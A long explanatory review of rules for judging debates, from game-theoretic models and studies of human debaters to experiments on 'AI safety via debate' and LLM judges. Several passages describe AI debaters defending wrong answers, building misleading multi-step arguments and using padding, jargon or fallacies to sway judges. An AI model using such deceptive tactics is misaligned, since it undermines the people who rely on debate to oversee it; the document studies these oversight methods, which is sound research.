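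Many people would want a debate rule to satisfy what Glazer and Rubinstein call the Debate Consistency principle. If argument x wins when the other side replies with y, then y shouldn't win when the other side replies with x. The order of the two arguments shouldn't decide which one is stronger.

The best rule violates this principle. Pro wins if the debaters name cities 1 and 3, and Con wins if they name cities 4 and 5, regardless of which city Pro names and which Con gives in reply. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every rule with only three mistakes breaks the principle. Such a rule has at most eight winning replies, but five cities form ten pairs, so in at least two pairs neither city is a winning reply to the other.

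### Bangkok, Manila and television

Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that ordinary people also judge a reply partly by the argument it answers. They asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. In the scenario, an opponent proves that it has got worse in Bangkok. The student can prove that it has improved in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but has time to mention only one. Of 38 students, 50% chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the researchers replaced Bangkok with Amsterdam for another 62 students, 78% chose Brussels.

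The students might have assumed that neighbouring countries have similar schools, so the researchers asked another group about television. An expert has written five reports, one for each weekday, on which of two channels is better that day. The opponent quotes Tuesday's report, and the student can reply with Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% of 58 students chose Wednesday's. Glazer and Rubinstein's *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* describes a similar question about a band, in which somebody praises the musician on the far left. In reply, 66% of students thought it more persuasive to criticise the musician next to him than the one fourth from the left.

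These figures are well above chance. But the students only chose between imaginary replies, and nobody tested whether a listener would find Wednesday's report more convincing. The researchers wanted more experiments.

Their explanation is that someone who answers Bangkok with Brussels seems to admit that Manila would have hurt their case. A listener who reasons this way makes only five mistakes if a reply to one weekday's report must be the next day's report, compared with 15 from counting arguments and tossing a coin.

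People may prefer nearby replies for simpler reasons, though. A reply about Manila may sound more relevant to a claim about Bangkok. The table of winning replies also follows no pattern that people would recognise, so nobody could use it in conversation. Glazer and Rubinstein tried a rule that uses only the terms "Far East" and "not Far East", and requires the reply to come from the same group as the first argument. That rule leads to seven mistakes, while asking one speaker for two cities from the same group leads to four. So if people had developed their habits to find the truth with those two terms, they would have stopped listening to replies.

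### One decisive rebuttal

Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a rule that produces no mistakes. Pro lists three cities where it says the ban worked. Con wins if it can prove that the ban failed in any of them, and otherwise Pro wins.

If Pro has at least three successes, it lists three and Con can't refute any. If Pro has two or fewer, every list of three includes at least one failure that Con can identify, so the listener has to check at most one result. The rule falls outside the main model because it lets Pro claim a success that it doesn't have.

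A judge who counted rebuttals could get this debate wrong. Suppose the state is PPCCC and Pro lists cities 1, 2 and 3. Con proves that the ban failed in city 3 and doesn't mention the other two. A judge who followed the dropped-argument rule could give Pro the win for the two claims Con left unanswered. But Con didn't answer them because they are true, and its one rebuttal is enough to show that Pro couldn't find three successes.

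The rebuttal is decisive only because Pro needs all three claims. If Pro had listed all five cities, refuting one would prove little, since the ban might have worked in the other four. In the earlier car-ban debate, Con answered three of Pro's five arguments well, yet Pro could still have been right if quieter streets and lower repair bills outweighed access to the hospital. For the one-rebuttal rule to work there, Pro would first have to say which claims its case depends on.

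Requiring debaters to do that would remove much of the advantage of making many short arguments, because every claim Pro included would give Con another chance to win. However, one careless mistake can lose the debate. In PPPPC, Pro has four successes but loses if it lists city 5 by mistake.

Another rule avoids mistakes without letting anyone make a false claim, provided Pro can admit failures as well as claim successes. The cities again form a circle. If Pro claims a success, Con has to prove a failure in one of the next two cities. If Pro admits a failure, Con has to prove another failure in one of the next two cities or in the one just before it. In PPCPC, Pro can win by admitting that the ban failed in city 5, because it worked in cities 4, 1 and 2. A judge who only counted points would have given Con a point for that admission.

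### More evidence than anybody can hear

Most motions involve far more than five relevant facts. Chevaleyre and Maudet, in *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, studied one-speaker rules with more facts. They found that asking for any *k* arguments works badly unless *k* is close to half the total. With 21 facts, for example, a speaker asked for any three favourable ones can nearly always name them, whichever side is right, so the listener would be wrong almost half the time. Dividing the facts into seven groups of three and requiring all three from one group cut the error rate to 21% in their experiments.

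A few good arguments from a well-prepared team are weak evidence that the team is right, since its opponents could probably have found a few as well. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, look for ways to detect which side had more good arguments to choose from. In their example, a politician asks two economists whether increases in the minimum wage have tended to help or harm productivity. Each has to supply four historical examples, and a side that gives a false one loses at once. The politician knows that one side has 32 genuine examples and the other has eight, but not which side has more. Since both can supply four, the politician can't tell them apart from the examples alone.

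The politician could add an arbitrary demand, such as a preference for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with 32 examples is more likely to satisfy it. Heckett and Conitzer's actual rule randomly marks some sets of four examples as preferred and randomly sets in advance which preferred sets beat which. If each economist knows what evidence the other has, the rule identifies the side with more examples over 99.99% of the time.

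A simpler version works even if the economists don't know each other's evidence. The politician ranks all 40 examples at random, and each economist presents the highest-ranked one that supports their side. The economist with 32 examples has the top-ranked one 80% of the time.

These rules measure how much evidence each side has, so they give the right answer only when more examples mean a better case. They would also be hard to use. A complete table of who wins for each pair of choices would need about 65 million rows and 65 million columns. Heckett and Conitzer prove that even deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large problem of this kind.

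### False claims and missing answers

Unlike real debaters, those in Glazer and Rubinstein's model can't lie. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, also leave lies out of their model, because lying doesn't help a debater if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check it and penalise the liar. This reasoning could apply to some real debates.

*Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) shows that a listener can sometimes reach fully correct conclusions even when speakers can prove only a little, as long as the speakers want different verdicts. Whenever the listener draws a wrong conclusion, one of the speakers gains by correcting it. In some of these cases the listener can believe one side until the other refutes it, much as in the rule about three cities.

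But the speaker who would gain from correcting a false claim has to know that it is false and be able to show it. A debater who hears an invented statistic for the first time often can't do either.

Silence is also harder to interpret in a real debate. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision-maker can trust people who have a stake in the outcome but can present only verifiable evidence. A sceptical listener can do well even with a single speaker. Van Rooij and de Jaegher (2013), in *Argumentation with (Bounded) Rational Agents*, describe the method as assuming the worst about whatever the speaker leaves vague. If a car seller proves only that the car has done less than 100,000 miles, the buyer should assume that it has done nearly 100,000, so a seller whose car has done 40,000 has a strong reason to prove it.

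This requires a listener who knows which facts matter and what the speaker wants. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between speakers isn't generally enough to protect a naive listener. But if the speakers' interests conflict strongly enough, competition can reduce or even remove the need for the listener to be sophisticated. That helps debate, where one side wins only if the other loses, but the result still depends on evidence that somebody can check.

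A speaker may also say nothing because they don't know the answer. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, considers an arbitrator who isn't sure how well informed each side is, and asks how the arbitrator's decision should change with the quality of their information. A small calculation shows why it should change. Suppose a fact is equally likely to favour Pro or Con, and that if it favours Con, Con knows this with probability *q* and always mentions it. If Con says nothing, then

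P(the fact favours Con) = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

If Con knows such facts 90% of the time, its silence lowers the probability from 50% to 9%. If Con knows them half the time, the probability falls only to 33%. A judge should therefore give more weight to the silence of a well-informed side. Treating an unanswered argument as true is like setting *q* to 1, which is a poor estimate when debaters have had 15 minutes to prepare or have run out of time.

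### Unequal reasons and judges who make mistakes

Real arguments also differ in weight. Kovařík and Carey model them as independent pieces of evidence whose weights a judge can add up. Each debater presents its strongest arguments first, and the judge's error depends on the difference in total weight between the arguments each side had no time to make. Suppose Pro has one argument with a weight of 5 and Con has four with a weight of 2 each. The full evidence favours Con by 8 to 5. If each side can make only two arguments, the judge hears 5 for Pro and 4 for Con, and wrongly picks Pro.

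Some true claims also take longer to defend than to doubt. If a claim depends on ten facts, its defender may have to establish all ten, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. A debater can stall by raising an objection that sounds serious but has a good answer, which forces the other side to spend time explaining it. If the judge loses patience before the explanation is finished, the judge keeps their first impression.

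Kovařík and Carey suggest a check for such problems. If changing the speaking order would greatly change the result, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. By that standard, the high rankings of teams that speak last in British Parliamentary debates are a possible warning sign.

In the model, evidence for one side is automatically evidence against the other. Spiegler (2000), in *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias in Multi-Issue Decision Problems*, studies debates where this isn't true. One politician proposes changing both the inheritance tax and the tax on income from capital, because the current system is inefficient. An opponent replies that changing only the inheritance tax would fix the inefficiency. Nobody is proposing that smaller reform, and the reply is as much an objection to doing nothing as to changing both taxes. Yet in Spiegler's model it can win the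 debate for the side that wants no change.

The result depends on debatable assumptions, including that a side that would win on each tax separately must also win when the debate covers both, and that ties go to the status quo. Arguments against a proposal then count for more than arguments in its favour. But if debaters can't use an argument about one tax and attack the same argument when discussing the other, arguments in favour can settle the debate by themselves. Spiegler therefore gives a reason to watch for this kind of reply, but doesn't prove that objections always beat positive arguments.

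Finally, Glazer and Rubinstein's listener never misunderstands the evidence. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) models debaters who sometimes accept an invalid argument. Further arguments bring debaters closer to the truth if they make no such errors, but can take them away from it if they do. When debaters make these errors, those who argue less do better in long debates.

The rule about three cities is also vulnerable to this. Suppose the judge accepts a bad rebuttal or rejects a good one 10% of the time. The wrong side then wins 10% of debates, slightly more than under the best rule for speaking in turn with a perfect judge. If Con can attempt three rebuttals and needs only one to succeed, Pro loses 27% of the debates it should win, assuming the judge's errors are independent (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). A rule that lets one rebuttal decide the debate therefore needs a strict limit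 on how many Con can attempt.

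## Debates in which the right answer is known

Glazer and Rubinstein could count a rule's mistakes because their model specified which side was right. Tournament results don't include that information, and nobody can look up the right answer to a question like whether a city should close its centre to private cars. The experienced judges who write motions for big tournaments also look for ones with reasonable arguments on both sides. If they succeed, each side should win about half the time, regardless of how well judges recognise the truth.

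Tournaments also assign the sides, so the best team is as likely to defend a false claim as a true one. If that team wins, the result is some evidence of its skill but very weak evidence about whether the motion is true.

### Debaters come to believe their own side

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, give a good reason not to ask debaters which side was right, even though they have just spent an hour on the arguments. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments in the British Parliamentary format. A random draw decided who argued for and against each of 19 motions, so any difference between the two sides' beliefs had to come from the side they were assigned or from chance.

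Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, and filled in one survey just before the speeches and another just after. In the surveys, they estimated how likely certain factual claims were to be true, each of which would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the EU, one claim was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Debaters also estimated the chance that the side for the motion would win most of the debates in the other rooms. Accurate answers improved their chance of winning a cash prize.

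Before anyone had spoken, debaters who had to defend the motion rated the facts that favoured it as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win in the other rooms. Schwardmann and colleagues put both effects at about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is smaller than most laboratory studies have found. A third measure, how debaters split money between two charities, showed no clear effect until after the debate.

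Hearing the other side for an hour didn't clearly change this. The gap on facts was 5.1 points after the debate. At the two online tournaments, where confidence was measured twice, the confidence gap went from 6.9 points to 7.9. Debaters could list more arguments for the other side after the debate, so they had taken in some of what their opponents said. A prize ten times as large made no clear difference either. Experienced debaters showed about half the effect on facts but just as much on confidence. At the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues still found a gap of about 4 points on facts the next day.

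A debater's sincerity is therefore poor evidence about the motion, but judges may still respond to it. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their side got slightly higher speaker scores, though the result was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

### Why lying might be a losing strategy

To test whether debate favours the right side, researchers need questions with known answers. Most such experiments come from research on AI. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed "AI safety via debate" as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems defend different answers to a question, and a person who couldn't answer it alone picks the winner. Developers could use the verdicts to train the systems.

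The proposal's premise, as stated in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a system will do better by telling the truth. In the original proposal, the judge also votes against any debater caught lying, and can treat a failure to refute a claim as evidence that the claim is true.

That last rule resembles how American school debate treats dropped arguments, but silence is better evidence here because the opponent knows as much as the speaker and needn't run out of time.

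Debaters can't always refute a claim they know is false. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano had people debate tricky physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument from many small steps. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could confidently say which step was at fault. To the judge, such an argument may look the same as a sound one. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that Irving and his colleagues had also asked whether people would understand the debates at all.

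### Early experiments with a hidden text

Michael and colleagues tested the idea with human debaters, most of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. In each turn, debaters could include short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

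Each judge received a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Somebody who stops at once and says 50–50 scores −1. Somebody who is 90% sure of the right answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.25, but being 99% sure of the wrong answer costs more than six points. Judges therefore did best by reporting honestly how sure they were.

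For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 sessions with an adviser, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Advisers who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. On average, the debaters needed to reveal only 3.5% of the story. When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage (judges were right 78% of the time, against 80% with an adviser), partly because GPT-4 was bad at finding useful new quotations.

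*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two later studies. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) also got good results from debates between AI models when the judge couldn't see the text, but the advantage shrank when the judge could. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge sees the whole problem. They found smaller gains over a single adviser, and debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

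Some of the early success may therefore have come from debaters fetching evidence. This is useful, since a judge can't read everything, but it doesn't show that people can tell a good argument from a bad one when both are in front of them.

### Correcting people's mistaken beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people who already had an opinion. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also be wrong about American policy towards them in the 1970s. About half the participants started with a false general belief like this.

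The experiment involved 507 people in five groups. In the main debate group, people chose one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In the group that questioned a single AI adviser, which could be defending either statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

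The gain is less impressive than it looks. The percentages fit 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. The group began below 50%, and people who are only guessing will tend to move towards 50% if they guess again. With so few people, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, or than the 48.8% scored by people who had an adviser.

A larger group provides some support. Its members' accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read a debate, though this gain wasn't significant after correcting for the number of tests. Across both groups, about 61% of people chose correctly after reading a debate, which is well above chance. Members of the larger group then discussed the debate with one another, but their accuracy didn't improve, at 62.2%.

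Carro and colleagues also regrouped the existing answers to see how judges would have done voting in panels. A simple majority was right 62.5% of the time. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence, from 0 to 100, raised this to 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate. If two judges choose the false statement with confidence of 30 and 40, and a third chooses the true one with 90, the third judge wins by 90 to 70. This works only if confident judges are more often right, as they were here. Judges who gave at least 85 were right 75% of the time, though only 28% were that sure.

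AI judges didn't benefit in the same way. All of them were weaker than the debating model, and some were much weaker.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so they had little room to improve and could easily be talked out of a right answer. When the researchers told models to hold a false belief, debate helped some of them, most of all Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even Gemini remained wrong about four times in five when it started from the false belief.

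Discussion among AI judges could make their judgments worse. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, members who were right but outnumbered gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while members who were wrong and outnumbered switched to the right answer 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the rates were 11.1% and 27.8% respectively. This supports choosing judges who make different mistakes, although the members of the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, which could explain part of the result.

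### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues changed the second debater's role. One AI model solves a problem and defends its solution. Another copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. Unlike in a school debate, neither copy has to defend an answer it would reject. In the comparison condition, there is no critic, and the judge sees only the first model's defense of its solution.

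The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid. The judge could see each problem in full, and the researchers could check every answer automatically.

They didn't measure plain accuracy, because a judge who approves everything can seem accurate when most solutions are correct. They calculated

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

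once for correct solutions and once for incorrect ones, and averaged the two. For correct solutions, TP is the number the judge accepted, FP is the number of incorrect solutions accepted, and FN is the number of correct solutions rejected. If 70 solutions out of 100 are correct and the judge accepts all 100, accuracy is 70%. F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions but 0 for incorrect ones, so the average is only 0.41.

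| Model that solves and criticises | Judge | Task | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The first three gains were significant and the last two changes were not. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions. In the three successful pairs, judges mainly got better at rejecting wrong solutions. A defence makes a solution sound right even when it is wrong, while a critic can point to an input that breaks the program. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent adviser didn't produce the same improvement.

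Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps only if it spots wrong answers better than the judge does and the judge checks its claims. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two. The explanation is sensible, but it rests on five pairs in which the two conditions always held or failed together.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later exchanges, the judges in the successful pairs gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A rule that counted rebuttals would therefore have scored exchanges that rarely changed the verdict. Later exchanges may matter more on harder questions, where the first objection could be misleading and need an answer.

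Fixed sides could also be part of the problem. Jiang and colleagues took expert-level questions on which two AI models gave different answers and at least one was right. In a standard debate, where each model had to keep defending its answer, the judge was right 49.2% of the time, about the same as choosing between the two answers by coin toss. When the models instead looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and could change their minds, the judge was right 62.1% of the time.

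Their explanation is roughly that

judge's accuracy ≈ P(models agree on the right answer) + q × P(models still disagree)

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. In a standard debate the models always disagree, so accuracy is just q, which is close to a half for a weak judge. Suppose that cooperating models agree on the right answer in 45% of cases, agree on a wrong one in 20%, and still disagree in 35%. Even a judge who tosses a coin will then be right 62.5% of the time.

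In the debates run by Jiang and colleagues, the judge is right mainly because the models work out the answer themselves. The paper assumes that both models are honestly looking for the answer. Irving and his co-authors proposed debate for cases in which one of them might not be, so the comparison doesn't test debate for its intended use.

### Tricks that help either side

A liar may not need a better argument if something else about a speech wins votes. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested this with four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote the speeches of one side, the right one in some debates and the wrong one in others. Each rewrite used one of four techniques: padding, needless jargon, logical fallacies, or arranging information so that an early impression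 would stick. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

The techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise get half the votes would get nearly 59%. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding, but none was statistically significant.

These debates weren't a fair sample of padded or jargon-filled speeches, because the researchers first showed each one to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the technique and none moved away. They rewrote the rest until those passed too. The result shows that such techniques can sway human judges, but 8.6 points is probably too high an estimate of their effect in speeches not selected this way. The padded speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, and being persuaded by that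 isn't obviously a mistake.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The gap could reflect a large advantage for speaking first, the opposite of the pattern in British Parliamentary tournaments, or a difference in difficulty between the stories. The side accusing the culprit always went first in two stories and always went second in the other two, and the second pair may have been harder.

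### Right verdicts and good reasoning

All these experiments measure how often the judge ends up right. They can't establish whether the side that reasons better wins, because an answer key shows only which answer is correct.

A judge can be right by luck. Suppose judges really work out the answer in a share k of debates and toss a coin between two answers in the rest. Their accuracy is then

A = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2A − 1

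If judges either worked out which of two answers was right or guessed at random, the 84% accuracy that Michael and colleagues found would mean that they worked out 68% of the answers and that about one in five of their right verdicts was a lucky guess. The 57.6% accuracy in the main debate group of Carro and colleagues would mean that judges worked out only 15% of the answers and that nearly three-quarters of their right verdicts were lucky guesses. Real judges can also be partly sure of an answer, but a group can clearly beat chance even when most of its right verdicts are based on little understanding.

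A judge can also be right for reasons unrelated to the arguments. Michael and colleagues noticed that debaters defending a wrong answer often took longer to write their speeches, so they showed the judge both speeches only when both were finished. Otherwise, a judge could have used the delay as a clue. Judges who had GPT-4 as their adviser were right more often when it was defending the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%), perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to spot. Judges wouldn't have that advantage against a skilled liar.

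Elasky and colleagues examined how AI judges had reached their correct verdicts. When gpt-oss-20B heard only from the model defending its solution, it did its own check of the solution in 82% of the verdicts it got right. After a full debate between that model and a critic, it did so in only 31%. In many of the others, it mainly summarised what the two speakers had said. Trusting a critic can be reasonable if the critic is reliable, but this one was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers.

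A debater can also reason well and reach the wrong answer. Suppose a debate is about why a ship's captain in a story turned back. The captain tells the crew early on that fuel is low, but a private letter on the last page shows that the real reason was fear. One debater quotes the remark about fuel, works out the distances and sensibly concludes that the captain turned back because fuel was low. If the other debater never quotes the letter, a careful judge should choose fuel, even though the right answer is fear.

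Judges aren't always plainly at fault when they choose the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer hadn't presented important evidence when it was needed. In 38%, the judge was plainly at fault for missing a clear argument.

In the captain example, the debater who argued for fuel knew about the letter from reading the whole story, so leaving it out was dishonest, even though every step in the speech was sound. A student with 15 minutes to prepare at a tournament may never have heard of the letter. That student could give the same speech word for word, and it would be unfair to say they had reasoned badly.

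Judges who give good reasons are sometimes more likely to reach the right verdict. In the detective experiment, judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But the experiment used only four stories, and the difference may have arisen because physical evidence happened to identify the culprit in some of them.

Testing whether better reasoning wins requires changing the quality of one side's reasoning without changing the answer it defends. The detective debates with added fallacies come closest. If judges reliably rewarded good reasoning, adding a false dilemma or a hasty generalisation should have cost a side votes. The estimate was a gain of 7.1 points, with an interval from a loss of 3.9 to a gain of 18.0. The interval allows for a small penalty, but the AI screening had already removed any debate in which the fallacies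 made one of the six models less favourable to the side using them. A fairer test would keep those debates and ask people who had read the whole story, but didn't know the verdict, which side had reasoned better.

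## Scoring AI systems that argue

Developers who want to compare or improve AI debaters can't use an answer key to score how well they argue. They often use a large language model (LLM) as the judge, because human judges are slow and expensive. The LLM can give one overall mark or mark several qualities separately. Researchers have also tried to predict the winner from a map of which arguments attack which.

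### One overall mark

In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models judge 631 opening speeches from earlier testing of Project Debater. Human experts had given 152 of them, and software had written or assembled the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side, and the models used the same scale.

To test how well a model could replace a human rater, the researchers took pairs of people who had scored many of the same speeches and substituted the model for one of them. Some models agreed with the remaining person about as well as another person did, and Qwen-72B agreed slightly better. The researchers also compared each model's ranking of all the speeches with the average human rating. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did badly, but size alone didn't determine performance, since OpenAI's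 o3 also did poorly.

Strong models often ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower marks. Qwen-72B and people both gave the human experts about 4, but Qwen-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings. A developer could use a judge like this to rank speeches, but its scores wouldn't be equivalent to human scores.

Five of the best judge models then scored 152 new speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five rated them above the human experts' speeches. This evidence is limited because no people rated the new speeches. The experts' speeches were also transcripts of people talking, which usually read worse than text written to be read. Some of the judges came from companies other than OpenAI, so a bias towards their own writing can't explain all five results, but models from different companies may still give high ratings to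 the same kinds of writing.

An opening speech also contains no rebuttals, so these results don't show whether an LLM judge can follow an exchange. An earlier system, *Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), judged whole debates. It analysed them one speech at a time, with separate notes on arguments, evidence, language and clash, and then chose a winner. In 22 British Parliamentary debates from major championships, its choice was a winning team 51.5% of the time, compared with 35% for GPT-4 reading each debate in one go.

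But 16 of those debates were knockout rounds in which two of the four teams won. Somebody picking a team at random would be right 43% of the time:

(6 × ¼ + 16 × ½) ÷ 22 = 0.43

Always picking the first team to speak against the motion would have been right 73% of the time. Debatrix was clearly better than GPT-4 at this task, but 22 debates aren't enough to show that it was better than guessing. The underlying models are also very old.

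### Separate marks for separate qualities

An overall mark can hide what a debater is good at. For *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 405B debate 20 experienced human debaters in 100 written-up, anonymised debates, each rated by five people. The model won 51.2% of the time. It generally scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality.

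Touché, a series of competitions for software that works with arguments, included a debate task in 2025. Each system argued against a simulated user in replies of at most 60 words, using arguments retrieved from a supplied collection. Annotators passed or failed each reply on each of four criteria. The table below paraphrases the definitions in Touché's *Retrieval-Augmented Debating 2025*. Its last two columns give the share of replies that passed, for GPT-4.1 and for the organisers' own simple system.

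| Criterion | What the reply has to do | GPT-4.1 | Organisers' system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Make at least one argument, but no more than one of each type of attack or defence | 95% | 35% |
| Quality | Follow from the retrieved arguments | 17% | 100% |
| Relation | Fit the conversation and oppose the user | 82% | 32% |
| Manner | Be clear and precise | 84% | 80% |
| Average | | 70% | 62% |

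The two systems' averages are fairly close, but their faults were almost opposite. GPT-4.1 clearly opposed the user but repeatedly went beyond its sources. The organisers' system always stayed within its sources, but two-thirds of its replies failed on relation.

Touché's summary of the quality criterion as "be truthful" is misleading, because the criterion checks whether claims come from the retrieved arguments. A falsehood copied from those arguments would pass, and a true fact that GPT-4.1 learned in training would fail if the arguments didn't include it.

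The competition moved on to other tasks, such as detecting fallacies (*Overview of Touché 2026*). *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) returns to the 2025 data, which covers 4,000 replies from eight systems, and compares the annotators' marks with those of six LLM judges. The LLM judges mostly agreed with one another, with correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.91 on quantity, quality and relation. They agreed much less with the annotators, especially on quality. A developer would have found good replies more often by picking at random than by using an LLM judge, because about 24% of all replies met the annotators' standard for quality, compared with only 15% to 18% of those that a judge passed.

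The judges' instructions seem to have included the debate but not the retrieved arguments. If so, the judges couldn't check whether a reply followed from those arguments, and probably scored it on how truthful it sounded.

In one exchange, the simulated user argued that photographs from space show the Earth isn't flat. GPT-4.1 was supposed to argue against the user, but it agreed and added more evidence that the Earth is round. The annotators failed the reply on all four criteria, but all six LLM judges passed it on all four. Although the reply was true and clearly written, it defended the wrong side, which must count as a failure in a score for debating skill but shouldn't in a score for correctness.

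Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, keep those two scores apart. Their method, TrueMAD, has four copies of a model answer a question, comment on one another's answers and then revise their own. An answer key shows how often the copies are right. A different model reads their replies and marks three other qualities from 1 to 10:

- **Rebuttal precision:** whether the reply finds the exact error in a particular argument, explains why it is wrong and shows how it affects the conclusion.
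- **Evidence independence:** whether the copy keeps or changes its answer because of reasons, and not because most of the others agree.
- **Novel contribution:** whether the reply adds a new step, counterexample or check.

In the car-ban debate, Pro's sentence about the bus would get a low mark for rebuttal precision.

The next table shows results on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

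| How the copies worked | Rebuttal precision | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Saw one another's answers | 3.84 | 77.9% |
| Also used different methods of reasoning | 5.13 | 77.8% |
| Commented on one another's answers (TrueMAD) | 5.42 | 79.3% |
| Did both | 5.24 | 81.5% |

Using different methods of reasoning made rebuttals much more precise but didn't produce more correct answers. The version with the most precise rebuttals wasn't the most accurate, so a developer who measured only rebuttal precision would have chosen the wrong version. Still, adding comments improved both scores on all three of the tests that Bao and colleagues used, so precision and accuracy are probably related. The marks came from an LLM judge, which may make the same kinds of mistakes as the judges in the Touché study.

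### Scoring the structure of a debate

In *Automatic Debate Evaluation with Argumentation Semantics and Natural Language Argument Graph Networks* (2022), Ruiz-Dolz, Heras and García-Fornes predicted the winners of human debates from maps of their arguments. They used 29 Catalan-language debates from a university tournament, averaging about 4,800 words. Annotators had split the debates into 7,810 short pieces and marked which ones supported, restated or conflicted with others. A jury had scored the teams' reasoning.

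The method first joins pieces that support or restate one another into larger arguments, and treats conflicts as attacks. It then uses Dung's theory to find sets of arguments that can be accepted together. Finally, a neural network uses the text of the arguments in each set to predict which side won. This combination predicted winners better than methods that used only the text or only the structure.

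The researchers tried two ways of choosing the sets. Under the stricter one, a set must defend its arguments against every attack, so in the car-ban debate Con's undefended hospital argument is excluded and never reaches the network. Under the looser one, a set only has to contain no conflicts. This gives 16 possible sets for the same debate, because each of the four attacks leaves a choice between the attacker and its target. Half of those sets contain the hospital argument, so it at least reaches the network.

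This collection of debates is small for both training and testing a network, and somebody has to map every new debate before the method can score it. The network also learns to predict the jury's decisions, so it will copy the jury's mistakes.

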